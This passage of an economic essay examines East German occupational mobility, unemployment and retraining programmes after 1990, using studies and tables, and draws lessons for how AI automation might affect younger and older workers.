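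These larger estimates may be somewhat too high, because they assume that low demand for a man's trade affected his pay only by making him leave it. Men from collapsing trades probably often lived in collapsing industrial towns, where any new job would have paid badly.

### How many people changed occupation

In a later article (2024), Spitz-Oener follows people born around 1930, 1940, 1950 and 1960 from 1989 to 1992. The figures below come from Rockwool Foundation Berlin's *Major professional upheaval* (2026), a press release about her research.

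| 1989 to 1992 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the same occupation, East | 17% | 17% |
| Still in the same occupation, West | 70% | 63% |
| Moved up, East | 23% | 22% |
| Moved up, East minus West | +18.5 points | +19 points |
| Moved down, East minus West | +15 points | +9.8 points |

Many easterners moved into higher-level jobs even as employment collapsed. One reason, according to Solga and colleagues, is that the GDR had filled professional and managerial posts on the basis of commitment to the state as well as ability. After 1989 political loyalty stopped counting and many older incumbents retired, which opened posts to qualified people the system had held back. Women had been held back more than men. Spitz-Oener's summary, *Regime Change and Occupational Mobility* (2026), notes that eastern women were better educated than western women in 1989 but no more likely to work in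 professional or semi-professional occupations.

Spitz-Oener's 17 percent is hard to reconcile with Mayer and colleagues' findings. In their data, more than 60 percent of the people who had a job in both 1989 and 1993 were in exactly the same occupation. They left out anyone without a job in 1993, whereas Spitz-Oener's total may include people who had stopped working, but that would explain only part of the difference. About 35 percent of jobs had disappeared, so if the 17 percent is a share of everyone who worked in 1989, it amounts to roughly 26 percent of those who still had work, less than half the share Mayer and colleagues report.

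The rest probably comes from how each study defines an occupation. *So Many Rocket Scientists, So Few Marketing Clerks* (Campos and Dabušinskas, 2008) reports that 35 percent of Estonian workers changed occupation between 1989 and 1995 if occupations are grouped into broad categories, and 50 percent if they are grouped into detailed ones. The lower East German estimate of change is close to Estonia's, while the higher one would be extraordinary even for a country leaving communism. The comparison with the West is more reliable than the 17 percent figure, because Spitz-Oener presumably measured both sides the same way. Even Mayer and colleagues found that at least two-thirds of people had to give up their job at least once between 1989 and 1993.

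### Better matches and worse ones

For some workers, the upheaval corrected a poor match between them and their occupation. In the GDR, the state steered school leavers into apprenticeships, and an official survey found that up to a third of apprentices entered occupations they did not want. Workers rarely moved between plants. Findeisen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming Institutions*, used social security records of about 2.5 million eastern men aged 25 to 54 to study what happened once people could move freely.

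In the first years after 1992, eastern workers were more than twice as likely as western ones to change firms in a given year. By 1999 the difference had almost disappeared. Average eastern pay meanwhile rose from 53 percent of the western level in 1992 to 67 percent in 1997. Findeisen and colleagues attribute about two-fifths of this relative gain to workers moving between firms and to firms changing in size. Large plants cut staff while their pay rose quickly. Most of the rest came from a pay rise common to surviving firms.

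Older men changed jobs the most compared with westerners of the same age, and most of those who changed firms also changed occupation. Colleagues of older men were not much more likely to change jobs than colleagues of younger men, so failing plants do not explain why older men moved more. Findeisen and colleagues conclude that the planned economy had kept older men in the wrong jobs for longest. Their pay rose mainly because the new jobs suited them better, and only slightly because the new firms paid everyone more.

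This finding and Gathmann's, that the same generation lost most, can both be true. Older workers started the 1990s with low pay because employers ignored their experience, and those who stayed in work then recovered some ground by finding jobs that suited them. Findeisen and colleagues start their analysis in 1992, when many of the unluckiest older people had already left work. They also say they cannot show cause and effect, because wage agreements, new machinery and western managers raised pay in the same years.

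Whether a new job suits someone depends heavily on the direction of the move. In *Skill Mismatch and the Costs of Job Displacement*, Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold (2023) followed more than 12,000 workers who lost their jobs when German plants closed between 1975 and 2010, and matched each with a similar worker who had kept their job. For every pair of occupations, they used a large survey to estimate how many new skills a person would have to learn and how many old ones would go unused, both measured in years of education. For example, a bookkeeper who becomes a financial controller mostly has to learn new skills, while one who becomes a shelf stacker mostly leaves old skills unused.

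Workers who found a new job in their old occupation earned 8.7 percent less on average over the next fifteen years than before the closure. Those who moved to an occupation that mainly demanded new skills lost 8.9 percent and caught up with the similar workers they were matched with within seven years. Those who moved to an occupation that left their old skills unused lost 22.4 percent and had still not caught up after fifteen years. About equal numbers made each kind of move. The difference persisted when the economists adjusted for the kinds of people in each group, so most of it probably comes from the jobs.

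The study covers ordinary plant closures across Germany, so it offers little evidence about what happens when a third of all jobs disappear. But it found that workers who change occupation in a recession tend to move to less demanding jobs. Solga and colleagues describe why this can spread when jobs are scarce. Highly qualified people accept posts below their level and push out the people who held them, who then do the same to others, until the least qualified are left without jobs.

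### Young and old workers when AI does more

The pattern in East Germany was almost the reverse of the one Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found in American payroll data, where only the youngest workers in AI-exposed occupations have fallen behind.

The difference arises partly because eastern firms lost their suppliers, customers, rules and machines all at once after 1990, so knowing how to deal with them stopped being useful. A firm that adopts AI today usually keeps its customers and its way of doing business. An insurance adjuster with 20 years of experience still knows which claims tend to be fraudulent and whom to call about them, while the AI drafts the letters that a trainee used to write.

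Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, have a more general theory of when automation raises the value of the remaining skill. Every job mixes tasks that take long training with tasks that almost anyone could do. If machines take over the easy tasks, the job becomes more demanding, so fewer people qualify for it and their pay rises. If machines take over the hard tasks, more people can do the job, so pay falls.

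Their main example is two American clerical jobs that computers changed over about 40 years. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and simple arithmetic and left them the difficult reconciliations. The accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 percent and their number fell by 32 percent. Scanners and stock systems took over inventory clerks' tracking and pricing and left them the counting and shelving. The inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 percent and their number grew by 175 percent. Across 303 occupations, the two economists found that a large increase in the expertise a job demands (one standard deviation) went with an 18 percent rise in pay.

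Under this theory, AI affects software engineers differently depending on their experience. When AI takes over routine coding, senior engineers lose the easy part of their job and have more time for design. Writing that code was the expert part of a beginner's job, so Autor and Thompson expect beginners' pay to fall, while more people may enter the field.

The 2026 data only partly fit this. Beginners are the ones under pressure, but in exposed occupations their numbers have fallen while their pay has hardly changed. Employers may be slow to cut starting salaries and may hire fewer people instead. Or AI may be taking over so many beginners' tasks that there is less work for them at any wage, which would reduce both jobs and pay in Autor and Thompson's account as well. Or firms may now want only people who can do the demanding work from the first day, as happened with accounting clerks.

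If AI improves further, these theories lead to different predictions.

| If AI mainly… | Beginners | Experienced workers |
|---|---|---|
| takes over written-down knowledge (Brynjolfsson and co-authors) | continue to lose jobs | keep or gain value |
| takes over the easier tasks in each occupation (Autor and Thompson) | find the job harder to enter | earn more, in fewer jobs |
| takes over the tasks that need long training (Autor and Thompson) | can enter more easily, at lower pay | lose their pay advantage |
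| makes firms reorganise so completely that old know-how stops mattering (as in Gathmann's findings) | have little to lose | lose more the longer they have served |

The first two rows resemble the present, but there is good reason to doubt they will last. They depend on experienced people knowing things that nobody can write down as rules. Autor and Thompson note that earlier computers could not learn such things because programmers had to spell out every step, whereas modern AI can because it learns from examples. In chess and Go, a person working with a machine beat either alone for a short period, and then the person no longer helped. In customer service, AI tools have helped new agents become good at the job faster, which already makes the skill their colleagues built over years less scarce.

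AI could lead to the same result as in East Germany through a different order of events. Young workers would lose out first, while their older colleagues did well. Once AI could also do the work that takes decades to learn, long experience would lose its market value too, and a 50-year-old would have fewer working years left than a 25-year-old to recover the loss. The early sign would be a fall in the pay of experienced workers relative to younger ones in the same occupation. Steady employment among older workers in 2026 does not rule out this outcome.

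Some of what limited workers' losses in East Germany would probably be missing under fast AI automation. East German certificates held their value because a treaty recognised them and the occupations they named still existed in West Germany. Neither would help if AI did most of the work a certificate covers, and Fedorets's results suggest that people who have to leave their trade lose heavily even when they are well trained. The gains that Findeisen and colleagues found are also unlikely to recur, because they came from undoing decades in which the state had kept people in unsuitable jobs, and market economies have no such backlog.

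Neffke and colleagues' finding about the direction of job moves should carry over better, because it comes from ordinary job losses in a market economy. If AI takes the more demanding jobs, fewer displaced people will be able to move up. At present, about as many move up as down, and the average loss is roughly 16 percent. If three people moved down for every one who moved up, the average would rise to about 19 percent, even if the loss from each kind of move stayed the same.

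## Why unemployment stayed high for fifteen years

Some East Germans who were laid off moved to lower-level jobs, but a large minority found no job, or found one and lost it again. Registered unemployment was higher in 2005 than at any time during the collapse.

### From 10 percent to 20 and down again

The unemployment rates below come from *Ausgewählte Arbeitslosenquoten II* (2013), a set of tables by bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education. Each rate is the number of unemployed people as a share of employees and unemployed people combined. The rates differ from Burda and Hunt's by a few tenths of a percentage point.

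| Registered unemployment (%) | East | Eastern men | Eastern women | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 11.9 | 6.2 |
| 1994 | 15.7 | 11.3 | 20.4 | 9.0 |
| 1997 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 21.6 | 10.8 |
| 2001 | 18.8 | 18.5 | 19.0 | 8.0 |
| 2005 | 20.6 | 21.3 | 19.7 | 11.0 |
| 2012 | 11.9 | 12.7 | 11.1 | 6.6 |

Eastern unemployment kept rising during the recovery that began in 1992. Growth then slowed to 0.3 percent in 1997, and the unemployment rate passed 19 percent. An upturn between 1997 and 2001 lowered the western rate by almost three points but barely lowered the eastern one, so the East's problem went beyond Germany's weak economy. Many people also stopped looking for work. Burda and Hunt report that between 1991 and 2000 the share of eastern men in work or seeking it fell from 86 to 80 percent, and the share of women from 77 to 72 percent.

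The 2005 peak is partly due to a change in who was counted as unemployed. That year Germany merged unemployment assistance, a benefit for people whose insurance had run out, with social assistance, which added unemployed people who had been missing from the register. bpb's *Arbeitslose und Arbeitslosenquote* puts the effect at about 380,000 people nationwide. If they were spread across the country like the other unemployed, the eastern rate without them would have been about 19 percent, slightly lower than in 2004.

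Eastern unemployment then fell for fourteen years in a row, to 6.4 percent in 2019. That rate counts the self-employed in the labour force, which lowers it. The 2005 peak, measured the same way, was 18.7 percent, according to the Bundestag's *Entwicklung des Arbeitsmarktes in Ostdeutschland* (2026), a government answer to a parliamentary question. The eastern rate averaged 7.8 percent in 2025 and was 8.0 percent in April 2026. The gap to the West has been about two percentage points since 2018. In January 2026 the seasonally adjusted rate was 7.9 percent in the East and 6.0 percent in the West, according to CEIC's *Germany Registered Unemployment Rate*. The national rate in November 2026 was 6.2 percent, according to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Arbeitsmarkt im November 2026* (2026).

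Unemployment was at first higher among eastern women than men, and in 1994 the gap was 9 points. Women also had the higher rate, 15 percent against 10 percent for men, in a survey that counts people as unemployed only if they are searching for a job and available to start one. Burda and Hunt used this survey to check some commentators' suggestion that many of these women did not want work and had registered only for the benefits. Married women with children were less likely to commute to western jobs, which left them fewer jobs to choose from. The loss of East German child care, a popular explanation, accounted for none of the difference between women and men in how long they stayed out of work. From 2002 men had the higher rate in every year except 2007.

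### How quickly a single shock fades

If everyone who loses a job in a single shock has the same chance f of finding work each month, the share still jobless after t months is (1 − f)^t.

| Monthly chance of finding work | Jobless after 2 years | After 5 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62% | 30% | 3% |
| 5% | 29% | 5% | under 0.1% |

If jobless people have a 2 percent chance of finding work each month, nearly a third are still jobless after five years, compared with about one in twenty if the chance is 5 percent. But even at 2 percent, few of the people who lost their jobs between 1990 and 1992 would still have been jobless in 2005. Slow job-finding after one wave of closures therefore cannot explain unemployment of 20 percent, and East Germans must have kept losing jobs.

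Unemployment settles at the level where as many people lose jobs as find them. If s is the monthly chance that a worker becomes unemployed and f is the monthly chance that an unemployed person finds work, that level is s / (s + f). A rate of 20 percent can come from s = 0.5 percent and f = 2 percent, where few people lose their jobs but those who do stay unemployed for years. It can also come from s = 2 percent and f = 8 percent, where people lose and find jobs four times as often.

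Real rates seem to have been closer to the second case. In the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt in 2005, 99,675 of 258,527 unemployed people, or 39 percent, had been out of work for a year or more, according to the federal employment agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, 2025). In a stable labour market where everyone has the same monthly chance f of leaving the unemployment register, that share equals (1 − f)^12, which makes f about 7.6 percent. But people also left the register for training courses, public job schemes or retirement, and those who came back from a course may have been counted as newly unemployed. The chance of finding an ordinary job must therefore have been lower.

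An average also doesn't show how unequal workers' chances of finding a job were. Suppose half of the displaced workers have a 15 percent chance each month and the other half have a 2 percent chance. After five years, 15 percent of all the workers would still be jobless, nearly all of them from the half with the lower chance. If everyone had the average chance of 8.5 percent, 0.5 percent would still be jobless.

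In this mixture, the average chance of finding work falls the longer people have been unemployed, although no individual's chance has changed. The other possibility is that unemployment itself lowers a person's chance of finding work. *Escaping the unemployment trap* (Merkl and Snower, 2008) describes skills and work habits wearing away over a long spell, so that each further month makes a worker more likely to fall into a group that employers consider unproductive. The paper uses this to explain why total employment recovered so slowly even though many individuals moved in and out of jobs. Both mechanisms were probably at work. A policy of getting people back to work early prevents the second kind of long-term unemployment but does little about the first.

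### High wages and the benefit floor

Eastern pay was far too high relative to output per worker in 1991, and this plainly destroyed jobs. High pay explains less of the unemployment in 2000, because the gap between pay and output had shrunk steadily while unemployment rose. The share of eastern employees whose firm belonged to an employers' association fell from 76 percent in 1993 to 34 percent in 2000. Workers at struggling plants accepted less than the industry minimum to keep the plants open.

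In 2001 Burda and Hunt still thought that wages were too high, but admitted that this was hard to demonstrate. They had better evidence that wages had risen in the wrong places. In the first year of the transition, easterners who chose to change employers gained 15 percent more than those who stayed, and the whole difference came from moving to another industry. After that, movers gained nothing extra, because wages rose so fast for those who stayed. Workers therefore had little reason to leave a declining industry before they lost their jobs.

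Benefits can raise unemployment by setting a floor under wages, since few people take a job that pays less than they receive without one. West Germany's means-tested social assistance started at a lower level in the East but soon rose to the western level. Unemployment insurance instead paid more to people who had earned more, so even workers who expected to lose their jobs gained from a pay rise.

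To look for a wage floor, Burda and Hunt sorted easterners into twenty groups according to what people with their characteristics would have earned in West Germany, then compared how pay and employment changed in each group between 1990 and 1999. If a floor had put people out of work, the lowest groups should have had the largest pay rises and the largest job losses. They did lose the most jobs, and in one version of the test their pay rose slightly more than other people's. But when the economists also used firm size, industry and length of service to measure skill, the pay of the highly skilled rose more. They call such tests rather weak, since nobody knows what wages would have been without the floor.

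The case for a wage floor is strongest for people without qualifications. Their unemployment rate rose from around 30 percent in 1991 to more than half by the end of the decade, according to *East German Unemployment* (Merkl and Snower, 2008). In 2011 it was still 31.8 percent, against 4.1 percent for graduates, according to the IAB's *Qualifikationsspezifische Arbeitslosenquoten in Ostdeutschland 1991 bis 2011, Männer und Frauen* (2013). But only a few percent of easterners had no vocational training, so a floor that raised unemployment only among them could not have produced an overall rate of 20 percent.

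### Machines and building sites

Governments heavily subsidised investment in the East, and firms responded by buying equipment that needed few workers. From 1991 to 1999, 60 percent of investment in eastern manufacturing went into capital-intensive industries, compared with 45 percent in the West. Industries that depend on skilled labour, which the East had in abundance, received 26 percent, compared with 39 percent in the West. Merkl and Snower, who report these figures, also show that capital per industrial worker rose from 10 percent below the western level in 1995 to 16 percent above it in 2002.

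Part of the rise in capital per worker came from layoffs, because a plant that dismisses half its staff doubles its capital per worker without buying anything. Much of the money that was invested was also badly spent. Between 1991 and 1998, the return on capital was about 5 percent in the East and 15 percent in the West.

Subsidies also paid for a building boom. Construction provided 10 percent of jobs in the eastern states outside Berlin in 1991 and 17 percent in 1995, when it employed more people than manufacturing. In the West the share was just under 7 percent. By 2000 the eastern share had fallen to 13 percent. Total employment hardly changed between 1995 and 2000, so other sectors only just replaced the lost construction jobs, which amounted to about 4 percent of all jobs.

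Between 1995 and 2000 the men's unemployment rate rose from 11.3 to 17.8 percent, while the women's rate rose by less than a percentage point. This fits the end of the construction boom, because building sites employed mostly men, whereas half of the eastern women with jobs worked in the public sector in 1999. For some years, construction work had hidden how few lasting jobs the new economy offered men who had left the factories. Construction is also the clearest source of the repeated job losses needed to explain why unemployment stayed high for so long after the initial shock.

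### Did western help do the damage?

Merkl and Snower combined most of these explanations in a 2006 paper, *The Caring Hand that Cripples*, and defended the argument two years later. They start with the pay deals that western unions and employers had negotiated for the East. Western benefits supported the high wages, and western job security rules made firms cautious about hiring. By the time easterners took over their own bargaining and labour costs came down, the region had fallen into several "traps" that kept unemployment high after the original cause had faded.

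Their model has one sector that creates jobs and one that destroys them. Each needs its own skills, which cost time and money to learn. In a simplified version, an unemployed worker would gain this much a year by retraining for the growing sector:

(chance of work there − chance of work in the old sector) × (wage − benefit)

Suppose a worker has a 50 percent chance of a job in the growing sector after retraining and a 30 percent chance of work otherwise. If the wage is €20,000 and the benefit €10,000, retraining raises expected income by €2,000 a year. If it costs €5,000 and the worker looks only one year ahead, as people in the model do, it does not pay. The chance of work in the growing sector would have to reach 80 percent to cover the cost. Firms open few jobs there because few people have the skills. A modest fall in wages changes neither decision, so unemployment in the region stays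 high.

The one-year horizon overstates the trap for young people, who could have recovered the €5,000 over a career, but it is more realistic for a 58-year-old. Merkl and Snower mostly support each trap with a pattern that fits it, such as capital-heavy investment or the departure of the young, but those patterns could have other causes.

The economists Hall and Ludwig replied in 2007 that labour market policy was "at best secondary". West Germany and most of Europe had similar benefits and job protection without eastern levels of unemployment, so they mainly blamed botched privatisation and too little demand. Merkl and Snower answered that the order of events made the East exceptional, because wages rose first and productivity was supposed to follow. They agreed that privatisation had gone badly but thought slower wage growth would have limited the harm. Merkl and Snower have the better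 case on demand, because the West had sent the East more than €1 trillion by 2008, and transfers paid for about a quarter of everything the East bought.

Hunt had also become more sceptical of wages as the cause. In her 2009 essay *What Happened to the Blooming Landscapes?*, written for AICGS, a German studies institute in Washington, she argued that twenty years should have been enough for prices and wages to correct for an overvalued currency and excessive pay deals. By her figures, hourly labour costs and hourly output in the east were both 75.6 percent of the western level in 2008, so the east no longer had a relative cost disadvantage. She suspected that subsidies had steered money into buildings and the wrong industries, and that the loss of young, educated people was holding productivity back.

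Hall and Ludwig's comparison with the West is a good argument against blaming benefits or job protection alone. It doesn't rule out the sequence of events as an explanation, because no western region had wages rise so far ahead of output. But if the East were in a trap that only a large shock could end, as Merkl and Snower argued, unemployment should have stayed high. Eastern unemployment had already been falling for three years when they were defending that account.

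### Why unemployment fell after 2005

Economists still disagree about how much of the fall in unemployment came from benefit reform, wage restraint or ageing. The best-known of the Hartz reforms merged benefits in 2005. Many of the long-term unemployed lost a payment linked to their old wage and got a lower flat rate, so they had more reason to accept a poorly paid job. The timing of the fall in unemployment fits this explanation, and so does the larger fall in the East, where more people depended on the old benefit. But the economy also picked up in the second half of 2005, which could explain the timing too.

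If lower benefits had made people take jobs faster, long spells of unemployment should have become rarer. In Saxony-Anhalt, the share of the unemployed who had been out of work for at least a year fell only from 43 percent in 2007 to 38 percent in 2024, while the unemployment rate fell from 17.4 to 7.7 percent. Under the assumptions used above, the monthly chance of leaving the unemployment register rose only from about 6.9 to 7.7 percent. The chance of becoming unemployed fell from about 1.5 to 0.6 percent. On this rough measure, unemployment fell mainly because fewer people lost their jobs, which a benefit cut does not directly explain. Both years came after the reform, so this comparison would miss any immediate effect.

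Wage restraint could explain that greater security, since eastern labour costs had been falling relative to output for over a decade and firms had become more competitive. It is a poor explanation for the later years, because unemployment kept falling until 2019 even though eastern full-time pay rose faster than western pay after 2014, cutting the pay gap from 24.8 to 14.0 percent by 2024.

Retirement removed many long-term unemployed people from the register, but most of the fall in eastern unemployment after 2005 needed new jobs as well. A worker who was 50 in 1991 reached 65 in 2006, so much of the generation that had lost most moved from unemployment to a pension, and smaller cohorts followed. But registered unemployment in the East fell by about 1.1 million between 2005 and 2019, while the labour force shrank by something over 100,000, from about 8.6 million to 8.5 million (estimated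 by dividing the number of unemployed by the unemployment rate in each year). Roughly 900,000 more easterners must therefore have been in work, some of them commuting west or in small part-time jobs.

### Which causes could return with AI

Some of the causes belong to 1990s Germany. A country hit by AI would not have outsiders setting its wages at the level of a richer neighbour, or a government buying machines for a region that was short of jobs. (Tax breaks for investment in AI could have a milder effect of that second kind.)

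In East Germany, taking a job could bring no extra income because benefits had risen to western levels. AI could cause the same problem by lowering wages while benefits stayed the same. Suppose a clerk earns €2,800 a month and would receive 60 percent of that, or €1,680, if she lost her job. If AI then cuts what employers will pay for her skills by 40 percent, her best offer is also €1,680, and she would gain no income by working, at least until her benefits ran out.

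The size and speed of the shock matter in any economy. In the hiring model that Merkl and Snower use, the chance of finding work depends on the number of vacancies per jobseeker. In a common version of the formula, if the number of jobseekers quadruples and vacancies stay the same, each jobseeker's chance halves. Displaced workers would therefore be unemployed for much less time if AI replaced them over ten years than if it replaced the same number in two.

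New firms would also need time to appear. The German government says low private wealth in the east still holds back start-ups, because founders need capital of their own. This lack of wealth is mostly a legacy of the GDR, and most workers in rich countries have more savings to draw on. The danger of a temporary boom is less specific to eastern Germany. Data centres could give the United States a small version of the east's building boom, though the extra construction jobs Goldman counts are only about 0.2 percent of American payrolls.

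High unemployment can also change what the next generation learns. Leibing (2026), in *Skill Substitution, Expectations, and the Business Cycle*, followed more than six million German school leavers with the highest school certificate from 1995 to 2018. When a state's unemployment rate was one percentage point above its trend in their last school year, the share who enrolled at university within a year fell by 2.1 points. Pupils expected less from a degree when unemployment was high, but their expectations of apprenticeships stayed about the same. Apprenticeships tie people more closely to one occupation, so they would be the riskier choice if AI were eliminating occupations. The study measures the effects of short-term swings, so it does not show how fifteen years of high unemployment affected eastern pupils.

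The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more about hiring in general than about workers displaced by AI. In Germany, the chance of leaving unemployment for a job was at a historic low in 2025, according to the Federal Employment Agency's *Year in review 2025* (2026), which attributes this to weak demand for labour and a poor match between the unemployed and the vacancies. The Bank of Canada has closer evidence. It found that unemployed people have more trouble getting into highly exposed occupations, but this covers everyone who applies for such jobs, whatever work they did before. Neither finding shows how long a dismissed translator or programmer stays out of work.

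Slow hiring would still make an AI shock last longer. In one hypothetical country, 1 percent of workers lose their jobs each month and 15 percent of the unemployed find work. In another, the figures are 0.4 and 6 percent, closer to the "low hire, low fire" market that Heather Long described in the United States. Unemployment is 6.25 percent in both. If AI suddenly put the same number of people out of work in each country, 2 percent of them would still be jobless after two years in the first and 23 percent in the second.

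## What retraining and public job schemes achieved

Eastern unemployment stayed high even though the German government spent huge sums trying to bring it down. Public spending to get people into work, known as active labour market policy, includes training, wage subsidies, job creation schemes and, in German statistics, short-time work. In 1992 it cost more than 9 percent of eastern GDP, according to *The Curse and Blessing of Training the Unemployed in a Changing Economy* (Lechner, Miquel and Wunsch, 2005). Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia spent between 0.3 and 1.4 percent of GDP. They had lost fewer jobs and had no rich partner to fund the spending.

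### Short-time work and the unemployment count

Short-time work normally helps firms through a temporary slump, and people go back to full hours when orders recover. In East Germany the employment agency paid for it even when the jobs were clearly gone for good. An average of 1.6 million people were on short-time work during 1991, which cost a third of the agency's eastern budget, ordinary benefits included. Another 760,000 people entered training that year, but a quarter of them took courses that lasted nine weeks at most and offered a skills assessment and some help with job hunting.

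Lechner and colleagues write that the main aim of short-time work in 1991 was to delay people's entry into unemployment and so keep the official rate from shooting up. Early training had much the same purpose, and caseworkers at the employment offices did little to match courses to people.

Short-time work and job creation schemes concealed part of the fall in regular employment. *The Transformation of the East German Labour Market* (Ketzmerick, 2016) reports that 6.9 million East Germans counted as employed in the second half of 1991, but almost a million of those jobs depended on these schemes. Regular employment had fallen from 9.7 million to 5.9 million in two years and then hardly changed until 1993, while the official count fell over three years.

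Ketzmerick argues that short-time work became a trap for many people on it. He compares farm and factory workers. The old farm cooperatives shed staff very quickly after 1990 and rarely used short-time work. Agriculture lost more than 75 percent of its jobs and industry more than 60 percent. Yet by 1993, people who had worked on farms in 1990 were hardly less likely to have a job than other workers. They had moved into construction, shops and local government, or gone west, while new employers were still hiring. Many factory workers waited for their plant to recover, and by 1992 few openings were left.

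The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show that everyone would have gained from early dismissal. About 2 million people were on short-time work at the peak in April 1991. If firms had dismissed them all that month, they would have competed for the same few openings, and the farm workers' head start would have helped them much less.

### Comparing trainees with people who did not train

From 1993 the agency concentrated on longer and more specific courses. Lechner and colleagues sort them into three kinds. Short training, planned to last up to six months, refreshed or extended skills in a person's existing occupation. Long training did the same but lasted about ten months on average. Retraining led to a formal certificate in a new occupation and lasted 22 months on average in 1994. Few people dropped out, and about a tenth of retrainees failed.

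The courses cost 7 billion marks in 1994, including 4.6 billion for trainees' living allowances. By then the allowance was the same as unemployment benefit, so the state would have paid much of that money anyway. Teaching and other course costs came to 2.4 billion, or very roughly 10,000 marks for each person who started.

The economists could not estimate the effect of retraining by simply comparing trainees with other unemployed people, because caseworkers had a lot of freedom in choosing whom to send. Instead, they used matching, which pairs each trainee with a similar person who did not train. Suppose a 35-year-old former textile worker took a course in 1993, and people with her schooling, work history and home region had a 12 percent chance of taking it. The economists look for someone with a similar background and the same 12 percent chance who did not take the course, and use that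 person's later career to estimate what would have happened to her without it.

The data came from social insurance, benefit and training records for about 1,300 trainees and 4,600 others, all aged 20 to 53, who had become unemployed in 1993 or 1994. The economists checked who had a regular, unsubsidised job eight years after the course began. The table gives the percentage-point difference between trainees and their matches.

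| Effect on regular employment after eight years | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short training | +13.0 | +20.7 | +11.7 |
| Long training | +3.8 | −11.2 | +11.0 |
| Retraining | +7.3 | +0.8 | +25.5 |

The 3.8-point effect of long training is too small to distinguish from zero. The loss for men on long courses is also doubtful, because it appears in the final month of the data and the effect could have been zero in almost every other month. Counting people without work as earning nothing, women who retrained earned about €390 a month more than their matches, and men who retrained earned about the same as theirs.

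Even after the successful courses, most people had no regular job. Eight years after starting short training, 47 percent of trainees had one, compared with 34 percent of similar people who had not taken the training. Training did not reduce registered unemployment. Time on a course, like time in a job, counted towards a new claim for benefits, so trainees could stay on the register for longer. Lechner and colleagues also suspect that many people who had been out of work for years gave up and left the labour force.

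### The lock-in effect

People on a full-time course mostly stop looking for work, so at first they do worse than those who did not train. Economists call this the lock-in effect. In the eastern data, the effect lasted longer for longer courses, and gains appeared only one to three years after a course ended.

If a course lasts L months and a share e of the participants would otherwise have been working, each participant loses an average of L × e months of work to lock-in. If the course then raises the share in work by g, participants make up the loss after a further L × e / g months. The table assumes that 35 percent would have been working, close to the share of matched non-trainees with a regular job after eight years.

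| Course | Work lost | Later gain | Time to break even after the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short training, 3.4 months | 1.2 months | 13 points | 9 months |
| Retraining, 22 months, women | 7.7 months | 25.5 points | 2½ years |
| Retraining, 22 months, everyone | 7.7 months | 7.3 points | almost 9 years |

These times are too short because the calculation assumes the full gain arrives on the day the course ends, though it also leaves out any rise in pay, which would shorten them. The average eastern retrainee was 32. Retraining could still be worthwhile at that age, with more than thirty years of work ahead, but it would make little sense for most 58-year-olds.

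### The bet on construction

Men gained almost nothing from retraining, and Lechner and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the occupations caseworkers chose. About 71 percent of male retrainees prepared for building work or related trades such as plumbing and painting, though only 11 percent had come from those trades. Thirty-four percent had been metalworkers and mechanics, but hardly any of the men retrained for those jobs.

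Many of the men who retrained for the building trades finished their courses just as the building boom ended in 1995 and 1996. Their choice had looked sensible in 1994, when unemployment was 6 percent among construction workers, 9 percent in the related trades and 15 percent among metalworkers. By 2002 it was 33 percent among construction workers, 28 percent in the related trades and 19 percent among metalworkers, so many of the men would have been in a safer occupation if they had stayed in their old one.

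Women who retrained mostly went into office work, health, education and other services. Caseworkers had used the same rule for them, choosing occupations with low unemployment at the time. Eight years later, unemployment in office work, health and education was still below the eastern average.

The retraining courses did little to cause the glut of builders, and the end of the construction boom would have hurt builders even without them. If the study's sample was typical, roughly 33,000 men began retraining for building trades in 1993, in an industry with about a million workers.

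But training for construction can't fully explain men's poor results. Only a quarter of men on long training were preparing for building trades. About half were preparing for office or technical work, where unemployment in 2002 was below average, and they gained nothing either. Research on later German retraining also suggests that the sexes differ for other reasons. In *Labour market effects of retraining for the unemployed*, Kruppe and Lang (2018) found large gains for low-skilled jobseekers, especially women. The gains varied widely between occupations, and an earlier version of the study found that health care was among the best choices. Yet women gained more than men even when both had trained for the same occupation.

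### How far to trust the results

Matching works only if the records contain everything that affected both who trained and who later found work. The eastern records did not include caseworkers' opinions of each person's motivation and ability. If caseworkers picked the keenest people for training, the estimates are too high. The economists relied on past jobs and earnings to reflect such differences, but the records began only in 1991 or 1992, so these histories were short. About 17 percent of the comparison group also went on courses between 1995 and 1997, which biases the estimates downward.

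Matching also counts a job as a gain even if the trainee got it ahead of another unemployed person. That matters little when employers are short of staff, but jobs were scarce in East Germany, so some of the 13 points probably reflect jobs that would otherwise have gone to people who had not trained.

Studies of other programmes and years give mixed results. Fitzenberger and Speckesser (2005) found that courses in specific professional skills raised eastern employment by 5 to 10 points from about 20 months after the start, and western employment by more. Fitzenberger and Völter (2007), in *Long-run effects of training programs for the unemployed in East Germany*, also found lasting gains from these courses, but no consistent gain from retraining or from practice firms, where people did simulated office or workshop jobs. Their results were similar for men and women. The retraining result conflicts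 with the 25.5-point estimate for women, which is based on only 161 female retrainees. Retraining probably helped women, but perhaps by much less.

Evidence from a different method supports retraining. German employment offices that had money left after the first half of the year sent more people on courses before the year ended, regardless of what the unemployed needed. Fitzenberger and colleagues treated these leftover budgets as close to random, which reduces the bias from caseworkers picking the best candidates. They found a large lock-in effect, followed by lasting gains from retraining and from longer courses in specific skills, but lasting harm from practice firms.

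The most discouraging results come from programmes that began between 2000 and 2002. Lechner and Wunsch (2006), in *Active Labour Market Policy in East Germany*, evaluated seven kinds of training and two kinds of public job scheme. After two and a half years, none had raised participants' chances of a regular job, and some had lowered them. People who already had good prospects fared worst, because lock-in harmed them most. *What Did All the Money Do?*, their study of West Germany, found that programmes from the same years failed there too, so the weak eastern economy can't fully explain the failures. Two and a half years is too short to judge courses that lasted almost two years, but long enough to judge those of two or three months, which also failed.

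On average, eastern Germans who trained in 1993 and 1994 were more likely to have a regular job eight years later, so the common claim that retraining simply failed is wrong. Short courses gave the most consistent gains, while retraining men for construction failed. But nothing in the evidence suggests that better courses could have ended mass unemployment. A gain of 13 percentage points for a quarter of a million trainees would be about 30,000 jobs, when more than a million people were registered as unemployed.

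### Public job schemes

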